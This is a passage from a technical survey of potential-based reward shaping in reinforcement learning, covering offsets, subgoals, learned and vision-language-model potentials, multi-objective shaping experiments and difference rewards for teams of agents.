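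Moves to a higher potential should pass this test, and moves to an equal or lower one should fail it. If they don't, the designer can add b/(γ − 1) to every non-terminal potential, which changes every shaping reward by b except on moves that end the episode. For a potential that already runs upwards from zero, the recommended value is

b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

This cancels the effect of both the starting values and the step reward. In the corridor, adding 4 to the potentials was equivalent to setting b to −0.4, which removed the 0.4 reward for hitting the wall.

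Müller and Kudenko first tested the rule on a square grid with a distance potential and γ at 0.95. The agent received 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and its Q-values started at −1, 0 or 1. For each starting value, only the matching offset b led to the best policy within 250,000 training steps. With the other offsets, the agent's performance did not improve in that time, although the potential encoded a perfect solution to the task.

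They then changed the reward to −1 per step. Again only one offset worked, but some runs learned quickly and others never did. With Q-values starting at zero, the rule gives b = 1, which lowers every non-terminal potential by 20. Any move that ends an episode then earns 20 more than before, even if the episode timed out. Some agents learned to return to the square where a previous episode had timed out. The offset is therefore risky when episodes are short or when it matters where they end.

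The rule also worked for agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1, the potential was the car's speed, because the car needs momentum to climb out of the valley. The agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and it did best with b = 1, which cancels the step penalty. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and receives a reward of 1 per step, and the potential increased as the pole became more upright. The agent learned faster and better with offsets of zero or below than without shaping, but it performed very poorly with offsets above zero.

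The designer also has to choose the scale of the potentials. If Q-values start at zero and the only reward is at the goal, the potentials should lie between zero and the goal reward. Suppose the designer multiplies the corridor's potentials by four, to 0, 4, 8 and 12. The final move then earns 10 − 12 = −2, so the robot's first delivery lowers the Q-value of delivering. The robot can recover from this with enough training.

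Long corridors cause another problem. If Φ counts the squares the robot has covered, moving from square n to square n + 1 earns 0.9(n + 1) − n. This becomes negative once n exceeds 9, so the robot loses reward for making progress late in a long corridor. If Φ is instead the negative distance to the goal, a robot more than nine squares from the goal gains reward by moving away from it.

Müller and Kudenko avoid this with a potential that grows exponentially. They rescale the original potential to run from 0 to 1 and raise 32 to that power. In a corridor of 20 moves, each square has about 1.19 times the potential of the one before. Multiplying 1.19 by the discount factor of 0.9 gives more than 1, so every move forward earns a positive shaping reward and every move back a negative one, wherever the robot is.

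### Subgoals and plans

Many people who couldn't rate every state can still name a few subgoals, or states that the agent should pass through. Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, collected subgoals from volunteers. Ten people each marked two subgoals on a map of four connected rooms and two more in a pinball maze. Five other people typed instructions for a robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it, after being asked to teach the behaviour as they would teach their child. All five gave the same two subgoals, which were to reach the object and then grasp it.

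Okudo and Yamada set the potential Φ to a positive number η times the number of subgoals reached so far, so the agent keeps its higher potential as it moves on. With the more obvious choice, where Φ is η at each subgoal and 0 elsewhere, the agent would gain γη on reaching a subgoal such as a doorway and lose η on the next step, even if that step were in the right direction.

They compared the two potentials with unshaped learning and with the counting potential applied to randomly chosen subgoals. The table gives the average training time needed to reach a set standard.

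| Task and standard | People's subgoals, counted | Random subgoals, counted | No shaping | People's subgoals, obvious potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four rooms: trips under 50 steps | 35.9 episodes | 37.7 | 53.9 | 376 |
| Pinball: trips under 1,000 steps | 63.7 episodes | 72.4 | 101 | 92.0 |
| Robot arm: 60% success | 75.1 epochs | 175 | 110 | 189 |

With the same human knowledge, the obvious potential made learning about seven times slower in the four rooms. The counting potential's advantage over no shaping was statistically significant only in pinball. Random subgoals did surprisingly well in the two navigation tasks, probably because many happened to lie on a good route (about 65 per cent in the four rooms and 20 per cent in pinball). None did in the robot task, where random subgoals slowed learning.

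These results also depended on scale. In both navigation tasks, the best η was a hundredth of the goal reward. Setting η to 1 in the four rooms, which made it equal to the goal reward, could make learning worse.

A count of completed subgoals depends on where the agent has been as well as where it is now. Bahrpeyma treats this count as an ordinary fixed potential on a larger state, the agent's position plus its progress through the list. The original guarantee applies to that larger state. The same is true of a potential based on a plan, such as the one Grześ and Kudenko built in 2008, which depends on the plan step the agent has reached. The designer has to supply the plan and a test for when each step is complete. Müller, Berg and Kudenko found in 2025 that incomplete or partly incorrect plans could still speed up learning.

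### Simplified models and demonstrations

The ideal potential would be the best return the agent can get from each state. In the corridor, these returns are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. If the designer uses them as Φ, each move right gets a total reward of 0 and every other move gets less than 0, so the robot can find the best action by looking one step ahead.

A designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, but an easier version may be solvable. For the delivery robot, the easier version could be a floor plan without people or furniture. Its solution gives each square a value, which becomes that square's potential on the real floor. Marthi (2007) showed how a program could do this automatically by solving an abstract version of a task. Grześ and Kudenko (2010) had the agent learn values for a coarser set of states during training and used those as the potential. Adamczyk and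 colleagues (2025) used the agent's own current value estimates, which require no knowledge from the designer. They reported faster training across a suite of Atari games, but their convergence proof covers only agents that store their values in tables.

Even an ideal potential needs suitable initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko used the exact best returns as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Agents with initial Q-values of −1 or 1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, while those with initial Q-values at or very near zero learned quickly.

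A designer who has no model can build the potential from demonstrations if somebody can perform the task. A simple potential is higher for states that resemble the demonstrated ones. Brys and colleagues (2015) used this idea and compared actions as well as states. Suay and colleagues (2016) inferred a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then used it for shaping. Okudo and Yamada point out that a teacher may need real skill to give a demonstration, for example to steer a robot arm, whereas anyone who understands the task can name its subgoals. But a demonstration shows how to get from one subgoal to the next, which a list of subgoals leaves out.

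### Advice about actions

A person may know what to do in a situation without knowing how good the situation is. *Potential-based advice*, which Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan introduced in 2003, gives a potential to each pair of state and action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Suppose the designer gives moving right a potential of 1 in every corridor square before the goal, and gives all other actions 0. As before, the robot has to add Φ(s, a) back to its shaped Q-values before it chooses an action. If those Q-values start at zero, moving right begins with a value 1 higher than any other action's in each of these squares. This has the same effect as giving the actions different starting Q-values, and it doesn't change the best policy.

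The designer still has to choose the size of the potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues' 2015 method learns a potential from any reward. However, Bahrpeyma reports that in tests by Behboudian and colleagues, the method lost much of its benefit when it was corrected to preserve the best policy.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, argue that translating knowledge into numbers is itself a source of error. Someone training an agent to play the shooting game Doom may know that losing health is bad and picking up objects is good, but has no instructions for how many points each is worth. Their method adds the designer's reward f with a learned weight z:

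R′ = R + z(s, a) f(s, a)

The program adjusts z to increase the agent's return under the original reward R. To test it, Hu and colleagues gave a pole-balancing agent a penalty of 0.1 whenever it made the pole more upright. An agent that used this reward unchanged performed poorly throughout training, as did one that used the 2015 method. In the version of the task with continuous actions, two of their three variants learned to balance the pole for about 180 of 200 steps by giving the harmful reward a negative weight. However, the method does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because z times f need not have the potential-based form.

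Live human feedback is harder to turn into a potential. MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that trainers tend to reward improvement over the agent's current level, so the same action may get praise early on and none later. A potential that stored the praise as a fixed number would soon be out of date. Their method treats the feedback as a judgement of how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

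### Temporal logic and automata

Some knowledge concerns the order of events, such as "collect the parcel, then deliver it." A designer can write this in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after something else, or what must always hold. Software converts the formula into an *automaton*, a set of states and transitions that tracks how much of the task is complete. Camacho and colleagues (2019) derive shaping rewards from such automata.

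For the parcel task, the designer could give the automaton a potential of 0 before collection, 5 after it, and 0 on delivery, when the episode ends. The same corridor square then has a potential of 0 for an empty robot and 5 for a loaded one. As with subgoals, the potential is fixed once the automaton's state is part of the agent's state, so the original guarantee applies. Designers can also build a potential from a ranked list of requirements to express priorities among objectives.

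The designer needs a correct formula and a reliable way to detect each event, but the potential is easy to inspect because anyone can compare it with the written task. Kwon and colleagues (2025) reduce the need for a good first version by revising the reward whenever the agent's success rate falls below a threshold. They prove that the agent eventually makes the most progress that the specification allows. However, their reward replaces the environment's reward instead of adding to it, so this proof does not guarantee that the original best policies stay unchanged.

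### Potentials that change during learning

Designers may want the hints to fade as the agent becomes competent. The natural way is to multiply the shaping reward by a weight w that falls over time:

w_k[γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

Bahrpeyma points out that this breaks the guarantee. Take the corridor potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the weight fall from 1 to 0.5 after the first move. A robot that has just moved right received the arrival term of the second square at full weight but pays the departure term at half weight. It keeps 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.45. A robot that stayed in the start square keeps nothing, so the fading weight has paid the agent for being in one place instead of another. The weight has to be part of the potential:

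F = γw_(k+1)Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s)

Each state then has the same weighted potential on arrival as on departure, as Devlin and Kudenko's theorem requires.

Bahrpeyma also separates potentials by what makes them change. If a potential depends only on time, the guarantee holds once time is part of the state. If it depends on a running summary, such as the number of visits to each square, the state has to include that summary. A potential based on the agent's own value estimates is more difficult because the state would have to include everything the agent has learned, and a guarantee for that enormous state doesn't establish the same guarantee for the original task.

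None of this ensures that a changing potential will help. Bahrpeyma compared 21 entries for methods that revise an added reward during training, and found none that both adjusted the reward according to measured performance and exactly preserved the best policy. Hu and colleagues' method, for instance, adjusts the reward this way but doesn't exactly preserve the best policy. Nothing in the theory rules out doing both, and Bahrpeyma suggests using a program that can learn from any information but learns only the potential.

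### Judgements by language and vision-language models

Müller and Kudenko (2026) follow this approach in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They use a vision-language model, a program that takes images and text and produces text. The designer writes one sentence, such as "Open a drawer", and the model compares pictures of the agent's progress. Zhang and colleagues (2025) had earlier used language models for potentials, but their method needed a hand-written translation of every state into words.

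The method first lets the robot move around and collect images. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks 20 random pairs of images and asks the vision-language model to describe what they share, how they differ with respect to the goal, and which is closer to it. The model can also answer that there is no difference.
2. It trains a smaller neural network to give each image a score r, so that the probability of the first image being better is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).
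3. It turns the score into a potential, Φ = 0.9 / (1 + e^(−r)), with 0 for terminal states. The potential therefore stays below the goal reward of 1.
4. It recalculates the shaping rewards of stored moves with the new potential, and the robot trains for another 4,000 steps.

A full run of a million steps uses about 5,000 comparisons. The researchers chose small models that fit on a single graphics card. They used Ovis2, with 16 billion parameters, for four tasks in the Meta-World simulator, and Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion, for three tasks in a simulated kitchen. They measured the models' accuracy separately, with 10,000 comparisons per task. Always choosing the first image would be correct 49.5 per cent of the time.

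| Task | Label accuracy | Learning compared with the sparse reward alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | Faster |
| Flip a light switch | 60.4% | Faster |
| Press a button | 59.4% | Faster, and faster than with a hand-designed reward |
| Open a window | 54.7% | Faster |
| Open a door | 48.5% | Slightly faster |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | Slightly faster |

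Label accuracy alone doesn't predict the benefit across tasks. The kitchen tasks had the most accurate labels, but learning was slower and less reliable there than in Meta-World, where the robot has fewer joints to control. Ovis2 was also biased towards the second image, choosing it at least 80 per cent of the time.

The most informative comparison is with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that learns a score from the same kind of labels but uses it directly as a reward. Müller and Kudenko added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. RL-VLM-F did about as well as their method on the window and microwave tasks, but it interfered with learning on the button, burner and light switch tasks. If the labels are wrong, using the learned score as a reward can teach the robot to do the wrong thing, while using it as a potential should only slow learning.

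To test how label accuracy affects learning, the researchers replaced the vision-language model in the door task with a program that gave correct labels at a fixed rate. Clear improvements began at 60 per cent accuracy. Below 50 per cent, agents tended to do worse early in training than agents without shaping, but they still learned the task, even when every label was wrong. Each setting had 20 runs, compared with five in the main experiments.

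Bahrpeyma questions whether the method has the guarantee its designers claim, because they cite the theorem for changing potentials but recalculate old rewards with the newest potential. Recalculating is safe only if the program updates both the arrival and departure terms. The published algorithm appears to do this, since it recalculates the whole shaping reward. Updating both terms preserves the best policy but doesn't guarantee that the robot's learning will converge.

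Eureka and Text2Reward give the language model more freedom by having it write the reward as program code, then revise the code after seeing how the agent performs. The resulting rewards can be detailed, but they replace the task's reward and are not guaranteed to preserve its best policy. Klissarov and colleagues (2025) compared several approaches and found that learning from a model's preferences worked better than asking it for numerical rewards directly, though the learned rewards were still noisy and sometimes encouraged unwanted behaviour.

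### Use with vector rewards

Mannion and colleagues tested hand-written potentials with vector rewards, but the experiments above with subgoals, learned weights, offsets and vision-language models all used a single reward. The guarantee for vector rewards holds wherever a potential comes from, so a designer could use any of the potential-based methods to build one for each objective. It is less certain that this would speed up learning, since a potential that pushes the agent towards one objective may keep it from exploring policies that favour another.

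The offset b would also need to be chosen separately for each objective. The delivery robot receives 0 for most moves on both objectives, but if it also had to save energy, that objective might give a reward of −1 per move. With Q-values starting at zero, Müller and Kudenko's rule would then set b to 1 for the energy potential and 0 for the others.

Vision-language labels may be easier to obtain for several objectives than for one. Müller and Kudenko note that some pairs of images have no clear answer, for example when the object is closer to its target in one but the robot has a firmer grip on it in the other. With a vector reward, the designer could ask about each objective separately and train a potential on each set of answers.

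## Choosing which reward the shaping term is added to

With a single objective, the environment supplies only one reward that a shaping term can join. With several objectives, the designer can do any of the following:

- shape the objectives separately, so that objective c has the reward R_c + F_c (the designer can leave some objectives unshaped)
- shape the weighted sum, by first combining the objectives into one number and then adding a single term, w · R + F
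- keep the shaping signal as an objective of its own, so that the vector reward gains a component.

Adding a potential-based shaping term to either one objective or the weighted sum leaves the best policies unchanged, so the choice affects only how the agent learns.

### Separate objectives or the weighted sum

For an agent that maximises a weighted sum, the two methods are closely related. With two objectives, weighting the shaped rewards gives

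w₁(R₁ + F₁) + w₂(R₂ + F₂) = w · R + (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂)

The term in brackets is potential-based, with the potential w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂, so the designer can get the same result either way for any one setting of the weights. The methods differ when the weights change, as they do when an experimenter trains an agent many times to find the whole front. An objective's weight scales a potential attached to that objective, but not one added to the weighted sum.

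Suppose the delivery robot has a weight of 0.1 on delivery and 0.9 on dryness, so its best route is the dry one along the top row. Its potential is again 2 for the left column and 4 for the middle one. The robot's first move then earns:

| First move | No shaping | Delivery shaped | Weighted sum shaped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right, into the puddle | −0.9 | −0.74 | 0.7 |
| Up | 0 | −0.02 | −0.2 |

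The potential encodes knowledge about delivery, which has a low weight in this robot's preferences. Adding the shaping term to the delivery objective barely affects the first move, because the low weight also scales down the shaping term. If the term is added to the weighted sum instead, it outweighs the penalty for getting wet, so a robot whose Q-values start at zero will at first prefer the puddle and take longer to learn the dry route.

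Mannion and colleagues expect shaping each objective separately to be more useful when the objectives have little correlation, and shaping the weighted sum to suit strongly correlated objectives. In the robot example, delivery and dryness favor different routes at the puddle, so no single potential is a good hint at every weight. If the second objective were saving energy, shorter routes would serve both objectives and one potential could work for both.

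In a complex task, a designer may have a general idea of which situations are promising but find it impractical or unintuitive to write a potential for each objective. That general idea is enough to shape the weighted sum. However, an agent that never forms a weighted sum can use only separate potentials, and an agent with a threshold also needs the corrections described earlier. Mannion and colleagues present their advice as an expectation and think the better choice probably depends on the task.

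### The Deep Sea Treasure experiments

Mannion and colleagues used both methods in what they describe as the first published tests of potential-based shaping with vector rewards. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine starts at the top left of a grid of 10 by 11 squares, ten of which hold treasure on the sea floor. It moves one square at a time in four directions, and a move that would leave the grid has no effect. Every move earns −1 on the time objective, and reaching a treasure earns its value on the other objective. The episode ends at a treasure or after 1,000 moves.

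The more valuable treasures are farther away. In the standard version, the values rise slowly at first and then steeply, which makes the front concave. Mannion and colleagues also built a version with different values and a convex front.

| Moves needed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 | 17 | 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard treasure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 50 | 74 | 124 |
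| Convex treasure | 1 | 34 | 58 | 78 | 86 | 92 | 112 | 116 | 122 | 124 |

The "good" potential guided the submarine along a staircase-shaped path just above the sea floor. Its values rose from 6 at the start to 124 at the largest treasure, and were 7 or less in the open water. It shaped the treasure objective. The "poor" potential shaped the weighted sum, and rose from 1 at the start to 10 in the upper right corner, far from any treasure.

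The agents used Q-learning with 100 weight vectors, evenly spaced from all weight on one objective to all weight on the other. The learning rate was 0.1 and γ was 1. Q-values started at the weighted sum of 0 for time and 125 for treasure, slightly more than the largest treasure is worth, which encouraged the agents to try new moves. The chance of a random move began near 1 and shrank by 0.2 per cent per episode. Mannion and colleagues repeated everything 30 times and measured hypervolume from the reference point (−25, 0).

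| Version | Policies found by every agent | Final hypervolume | Hypervolume of the true front |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 2 of 10 | 762 | 1,155 |
| Convex | 10 of 10 | 2,166 | 2,166 |

The final results were the same without shaping, with the good potential and with the poor one. In the standard version, all the agents ended with the nearest and farthest treasures. The good potential sped up learning in both versions, and the poor one slowed it.

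These results are weaker evidence for the invariance theorem than they appear, at least for the good potential, because the experiment could not have exposed a mistake in the terminal potential. The good potential gives each treasure square a potential equal to its treasure's value, so the guarantee requires an extra move into an absorbing state with a potential of zero. Without that move, a route to a treasure worth T would have a shaped treasure return of 2T − 6. Doubling the treasure objective has the same effect as changing the weights, and a sweep of 100 weights would still have found two policies in the standard version and ten in the convex one. The poor potential is zero at every treasure, so it does not need the extra move.

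The experiments don't show whether it is better to shape the objectives separately or to shape their weighted sum. They always applied the good potential to the treasure objective and the poor one to the weighted sum, so the effect of where the shaping is added can't be separated from the effect of the potential's quality. The treasure weight also scales the good potential's effect but not the poor one's. With a weight of 0.05 on treasure, an increase of 6 in the good potential adds only 0.3 to the agent's reward. The poor potential still adds 1 for each move right along the surface, which more than cancels the weighted time penalty of 0.95. A fair comparison would use the same potential both ways.

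### Why good shaping briefly found more policies

In the standard version, the hypervolume of the agents with the good potential rose above 762 early in training, then fell back to that value by the end. Mannion and colleagues found that these agents sampled policies in the concave part of the front.

As with the delivery robot's ramp, an agent that knows all the values won't choose these policies at any weight. The largest treasure scores higher than the one worth 50 whenever the weight on treasure is above 0.063, and the nearest treasure scores higher than it whenever the weight is below 0.21.

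Early in training, the agent didn't know the values. The good potential kept it on the staircase, which passes close to the middle treasures, and random moves probably made it drop onto them often. Those visits counted toward the hypervolume because it depends on the unweighted rewards. As the Q-values became accurate and random moves became rare, each agent settled on whichever end suited its weight.

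Shaping therefore improved exploration but did not change which routes the agents could retain under the weighted sum. Storing the best routes seen during training would have given a better set than the trained agents' final routes. For the agents to retain the middle routes, the designer has to replace the weighted sum.

### Keeping the signal as a separate objective

Giving a potential-based shaping signal its own component of the vector reward doesn't create a useful objective. The shaping terms telescope, so every policy has the same total on that component, −Φ(s₀), and the component can't favour one policy over another. A designer who wants a separate objective for side effects needs a term whose total depends on the policy.

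*Multi-objectivisation* avoids the problem by adding each signal to a copy of the task's reward. The term comes from evolutionary search, where it means turning a problem with one objective into a problem with several in order to solve the original more easily. Brys, Nowé and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Correlated Reward and Shaping Signals by Measuring Confidence*, apply it to reinforcement learning. With three potentials, the agent receives the vector

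(R + F₁, R + F₂, R + F₃)

A policy with return V on the original task has returns of V − Φ₁(s₀), V − Φ₂(s₀) and V − Φ₃(s₀) on the three components. The policy that is best on one component is best on all of them, so the Pareto front is a single point and there are no trade-offs. But the components' shaping rewards guide the agent differently during learning, and one may be useful where another is misleading.

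Brys and colleagues define a wider class of problems that includes these, called problems with *correlated objectives*. For each objective, the designer sets a tolerance ε, the largest difference that doesn't matter. The objectives are correlated if none of them varies by more than its own ε across all the policies that come within ε of the best on at least one objective. The designer then cares how quickly the agent finds one of these policies, not which one it finds.

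The delivery robot's objectives fail this test. The collection includes the policy of never moving, because it keeps the robot perfectly dry, and that policy's delivery return is 0. It also includes the puddle route, whose delivery return is 9. For traffic lights, in contrast, cutting the average delay and letting more cars through are nearly the same goal.

### Deciding which signal to trust

A designer could combine correlated signals with fixed weights, but a hint that is reliable in one part of the state space may be unreliable elsewhere. Brys and colleagues' *adaptive objective selection* chooses a signal separately in each state. Before every action, the agent does the following:

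1. For each signal o, it looks up its current estimates Q(s, a, o) for all the actions available.
2. It measures how clearly those estimates distinguish the actions from one another.
3. It picks the signal with the clearest distinction and chooses its action from that signal's Q-values alone.

After the move, it updates the Q-values for all the signals, so the unused ones keep learning from the same experience.

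The second step needs more than the Q-values, because a large gap between two actions means little if both estimates are noisy. The agent could store the variance of each estimate or a list of recent samples, but this takes extra memory. Brys and colleagues instead use a property of *tile coding*, a common way to store Q-values when the state space is too large for a table. The program lays several overlapping grids over the state space and learns a number for each action in every cell. A state falls into one cell of each grid, and an action's Q-value in that state is the sum of its numbers in those cells. With 32 grids, the agent has 32 numbers for each action and can treat them as samples. It compares two actions cell by cell with a paired t-test, a standard statistical test of whether two sets of matched numbers really differ.

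Suppose there are only four grids and two actions, left and right. For one signal, the numbers for right exceed those for left by 0.10, 0.12, 0.09 and 0.09. For a second signal, the same differences are 5, −3, 6 and 0. The average difference is only 0.1 for the first signal and 2 for the second, but the first signal's differences vary much less relative to their average, so its test statistic is about 14, compared with 0.9 for the second. The agent therefore follows the first signal. Multiplying a signal by ten would multiply both the average difference and the spread by ten and leave the statistic unchanged, so the designer doesn't have to tune the signals' relative sizes.

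Steady estimates can still be wrong, particularly early in learning. With tabular Q-learning and potential-based signals, the estimates for every signal eventually converge to their true values, and the best actions are then the same under every signal.

The method would handle conflicting objectives badly. If the robot's signals were delivery and dryness, it would ignore delivery wherever its dryness estimates were steadier, regardless of the weights the designer intended. A designer with conflicting objectives could keep several shaped copies of each objective and choose only among copies of the same objective, but Brys and colleagues did not test this.

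### Tests with traffic lights and a pursuit game

Brys and colleagues first tested the methods without shaping, on a problem with naturally correlated objectives. A separate agent controlled the lights at each of four simulated intersections and chose every two seconds whether to change them. Each agent observed the times since its last two changes and the relative lengths of the queues at red and green. They ran each method 100 times for 30,000 simulated seconds.

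| Reward used | Final average delay (seconds) | Cumulative delay score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay alone | 38.9 | 21,747 |
| Throughput alone | 55.3 | 32,617 |
| Weighted sum with tuned weights | 38.8 | 21,154 |
| Adaptive selection | 38.6 | 20,927 |

Final delays were nearly equal for all but the throughput agents, so adaptive selection mostly helped by speeding up learning, and the benefit was small. It also saved the work of tuning the weights. The adaptive agents made good use of throughput, although it was a poor signal by itself. They followed it more than 70 per cent of the time, especially when the queue at the green light was longer. They used delay more when the queues were balanced or when the longer queue was at the red light, where cars quickly accumulate delay.

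The second test used shaping to turn a task with one reward into a multi-objective one. Two predators chased a prey on a 20-by-20 grid. The prey moved at random a fifth of the time and fled the rest of the time. Both predators received a reward of 1 when either caught the prey and 0 otherwise. Three hand-designed potentials rewarded a predator for being close to the prey, for being on the opposite side of it from the other predator, and for keeping away from the other predator.

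Brys and colleagues ran the experiment with the potentials rescaled to similar, small sizes and again with their natural sizes. Each method had 1,000 runs of 1,000 episodes. The table gives the number of steps needed to catch the prey at the end of training and the total number of steps over all episodes.

| Shaping | Rescaled: final | Rescaled: total | Natural size: final | Natural size: total |
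| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 117 | 211,637 | 117 | 211,581 |
| Proximity | 90 | 131,136 | 452 | 480,046 |
| Angle | 110 | 210,428 | 111 | 242,694 |
| Separation | 102 | 251,679 | 1,257 | 1,368,830 |
| Weighted sum of all three | 94 | 151,763 | 103 | 202,852 |
| Adaptive selection | 88 | 125,668 | 88 | 134,494 |

With rescaled potentials, adaptive selection needed only 4 per cent fewer steps in total than proximity shaping, so a designer who already knew that proximity was the best hint would have gained little from the more complicated method. Tuning the weights of the combined potential didn't make it better than proximity alone.

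The main advantage of adaptive selection appears when the shaping signals keep their natural sizes. Separation shaping alone was disastrous, although it met the conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged if the potential was zero at the end of each episode. With the predators 20 squares apart, the move that caught the prey would then earn 1 − 20 = −19, so catching it would at first look like a mistake. Adaptive selection, choosing among the same oversized signals, needed only 7 per cent more steps than with the rescaled ones. The agents relied on proximity far from the prey, on separation at middle distances, and on angle when they were close to the prey and on the same side of it. Brys and colleagues point out that this pattern makes sense but would have been hard to specify in advance.

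### Ensembles of shapings

Using only one signal for each decision discards what the others could contribute. An *ensemble* is a set of decision makers trained on the same task, whose choices are combined, for example by a vote. This works best when the members make different mistakes, because a majority is then more likely to be right than any one member. The members usually differ because they are trained with different algorithms or data.

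Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objectivization and ensembles of shapings in reinforcement learning*, add "diversity of evaluation", giving each ensemble member a different reward for the same task. Each potential produces one such reward. In the pursuit game, one member could learn with the proximity potential, another with the angle potential and a third with the separation potential. If two of the three preferred moving left, the predator would move left.

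An ensemble can also include the same potential at several scales. *Multi-Scale Reward Shaping via an Off-Policy Ensemble*, by Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, uses such an ensemble to avoid tuning the scale in advance, which normally means training the agent from the beginning with each candidate scale. The ensemble's members learn *off-policy*, from actions that another policy chose, so a single stream of experience can train all of them. The extra members require more computation but no additional trials in the environment.

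Gupta's (2024) undergraduate project, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used the term multi-objectivisation more loosely. The agent in its version of Mountain Car got stuck in poor behaviour because it received too few positive rewards. Gupta redesigned the reward around pairs of objectives, time with speed and movement with speed, and trained a neural network on weighted sums of them. Gupta concluded that shaping was a workable way to multi-objectivise a task and that the weights could significantly affect performance. But unless the speed reward is potential-based, changing its weight can change the best policy as well as how fast the agent learns.

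### Algorithms that learn many policies at once

Mannion and colleagues knew of no test of potential-based shaping with an algorithm that learns many policies in a single run, such as Pareto Q-learning, and left this for later work. A limited search of work since 2017 found none. The gap matters because these algorithms can find the middle routes that the weighted-sum agents in Deep Sea Treasure sampled and then abandoned.

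Separate potentials move the front without changing its shape, so in theory they should not affect any part of the algorithm that uses only dominance or the distance between return vectors. Parts that compare return vectors with a fixed point need a correction, just as thresholds do.

The algorithm in *C-MORL* (2024) first trains a few policies, then extends those in sparse parts of the front. It finds the sparse parts by measuring the distances between the policies' returns, which shaping doesn't change. It then makes constrained updates to reach new parts of the front. If shaping lowers the return on objective c by Φ_c(s₀), the designer has to lower any minimum set for that return by the same amount. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) also looks for large gaps in the front and fine-tunes the policies around them, so similar reasoning applies to its search for gaps.

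The algorithm in *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) may be the easiest to combine with shaping, because it splits the search for the front into a series of single-objective problems. It repeatedly picks a reference point and looks for a policy that beats the point on every objective. If it finds one, it adds the policy to the front; otherwise, it rules out every outcome that would have beaten the point. Unlike a weighted sum, this can find policies in concave parts of the front. Röpke and colleagues prove that the search covers the front to within a chosen tolerance, provided the method for solving each problem is reliable.

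For the delivery robot, a reference point of (8, −0.8) leads to the ramp, whose outcome is (8.1, −0.7). With starting potentials of 2 for delivery and −0.5 for dryness, the ramp's shaped outcome is (6.1, −0.2), so the reference point should move to (6, −0.3). If it stayed at (8, −0.8), no shaped outcome would reach 8 on delivery, and the algorithm would wrongly rule out the region containing the ramp. The simplest precaution is to calculate every reference point from shaped returns, or to convert all returns back before comparing them.

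These corrections preserve the front but don't ensure faster learning, because a potential can narrow the agent's exploration. The staircase in Deep Sea Treasure happened to pass near every treasure. A potential that led straight to the largest treasure might have helped the agent find it sooner but delayed finding the other nine.

Prior knowledge can also be used without a potential. In *Demonstration-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) use demonstrations to guide exploration, and believe their multiobjective algorithm is the first to do so. They had to allow for imperfect demonstrations, which could lead the agent to a worse policy. A designer could instead turn the same demonstrations into a potential for each objective, so that poor demonstrations would not change the best trade-offs.

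## Shaping rewards for several agents with shared objectives

When several agents share objectives, such as a fleet of robots serving one building, each agent's results depend on what the others do. An agent can learn little about its own contribution from a reward that measures the whole team's performance. This is called the *credit assignment* problem. Designers can ease it with potential-based rewards or with difference rewards, which estimate each agent's contribution.

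### Team rewards, local rewards and difference rewards

Suppose three delivery robots on the same floor share the objectives of delivering parcels and avoiding puddles. Robot A delivers two parcels and stays dry, and robot B delivers one parcel but drives through a puddle. Robot C delivers nothing and blocks a doorway, which stops A from delivering a third. The team's vector reward is (3, −1).

If the designer gives this team reward to every robot, C earns as much as A and gets no sign that it did harm. Suppose C stays out of the doorway the next day, while A and B happen to try some bad moves. The team reward falls, which lowers C's Q-values for staying out of the doorway. The designer could instead give each robot a *local reward* for its own deliveries and puddles, but C would then earn (0, 0) whether or not it blocked the doorway.

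A *difference reward*, an idea that Wolpert and colleagues published in 2000, is the team's result minus the result had one agent not contributed:

Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ

G is the team reward, and G₋ᵢ is the *counterfactual*, the team reward without agent i. With several objectives, the designer subtracts G₋ᵢ from G separately for each one.

| Robot | Team reward | Local reward | Team's result without it | Difference reward |
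| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |
| B | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| C | (3, −1) | (0, 0) | (4, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Only the difference reward penalises C for being in the way. The designer can compute the counterfactual by removing the agent or replacing its action with a default, such as standing still.

A single program could avoid the problem by learning a value for every combination of the agents' actions, but nine agents with 101 actions each have about 10¹⁸ combinations. The learning agents in Mannion and colleagues' experiments, described below, are therefore *independent learners*. Each runs Q-learning with its own table and treats the others as part of the environment.

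### Potentials and the choice of equilibrium

A *joint policy* consists of one policy for each agent. It is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent problem, in which shaping can't change the best policy, so its best responses to the others are the same with and without shaping. In 2017, Mannion and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping also preserves the Pareto relation between joint policies, as it does between a single agent's policies.

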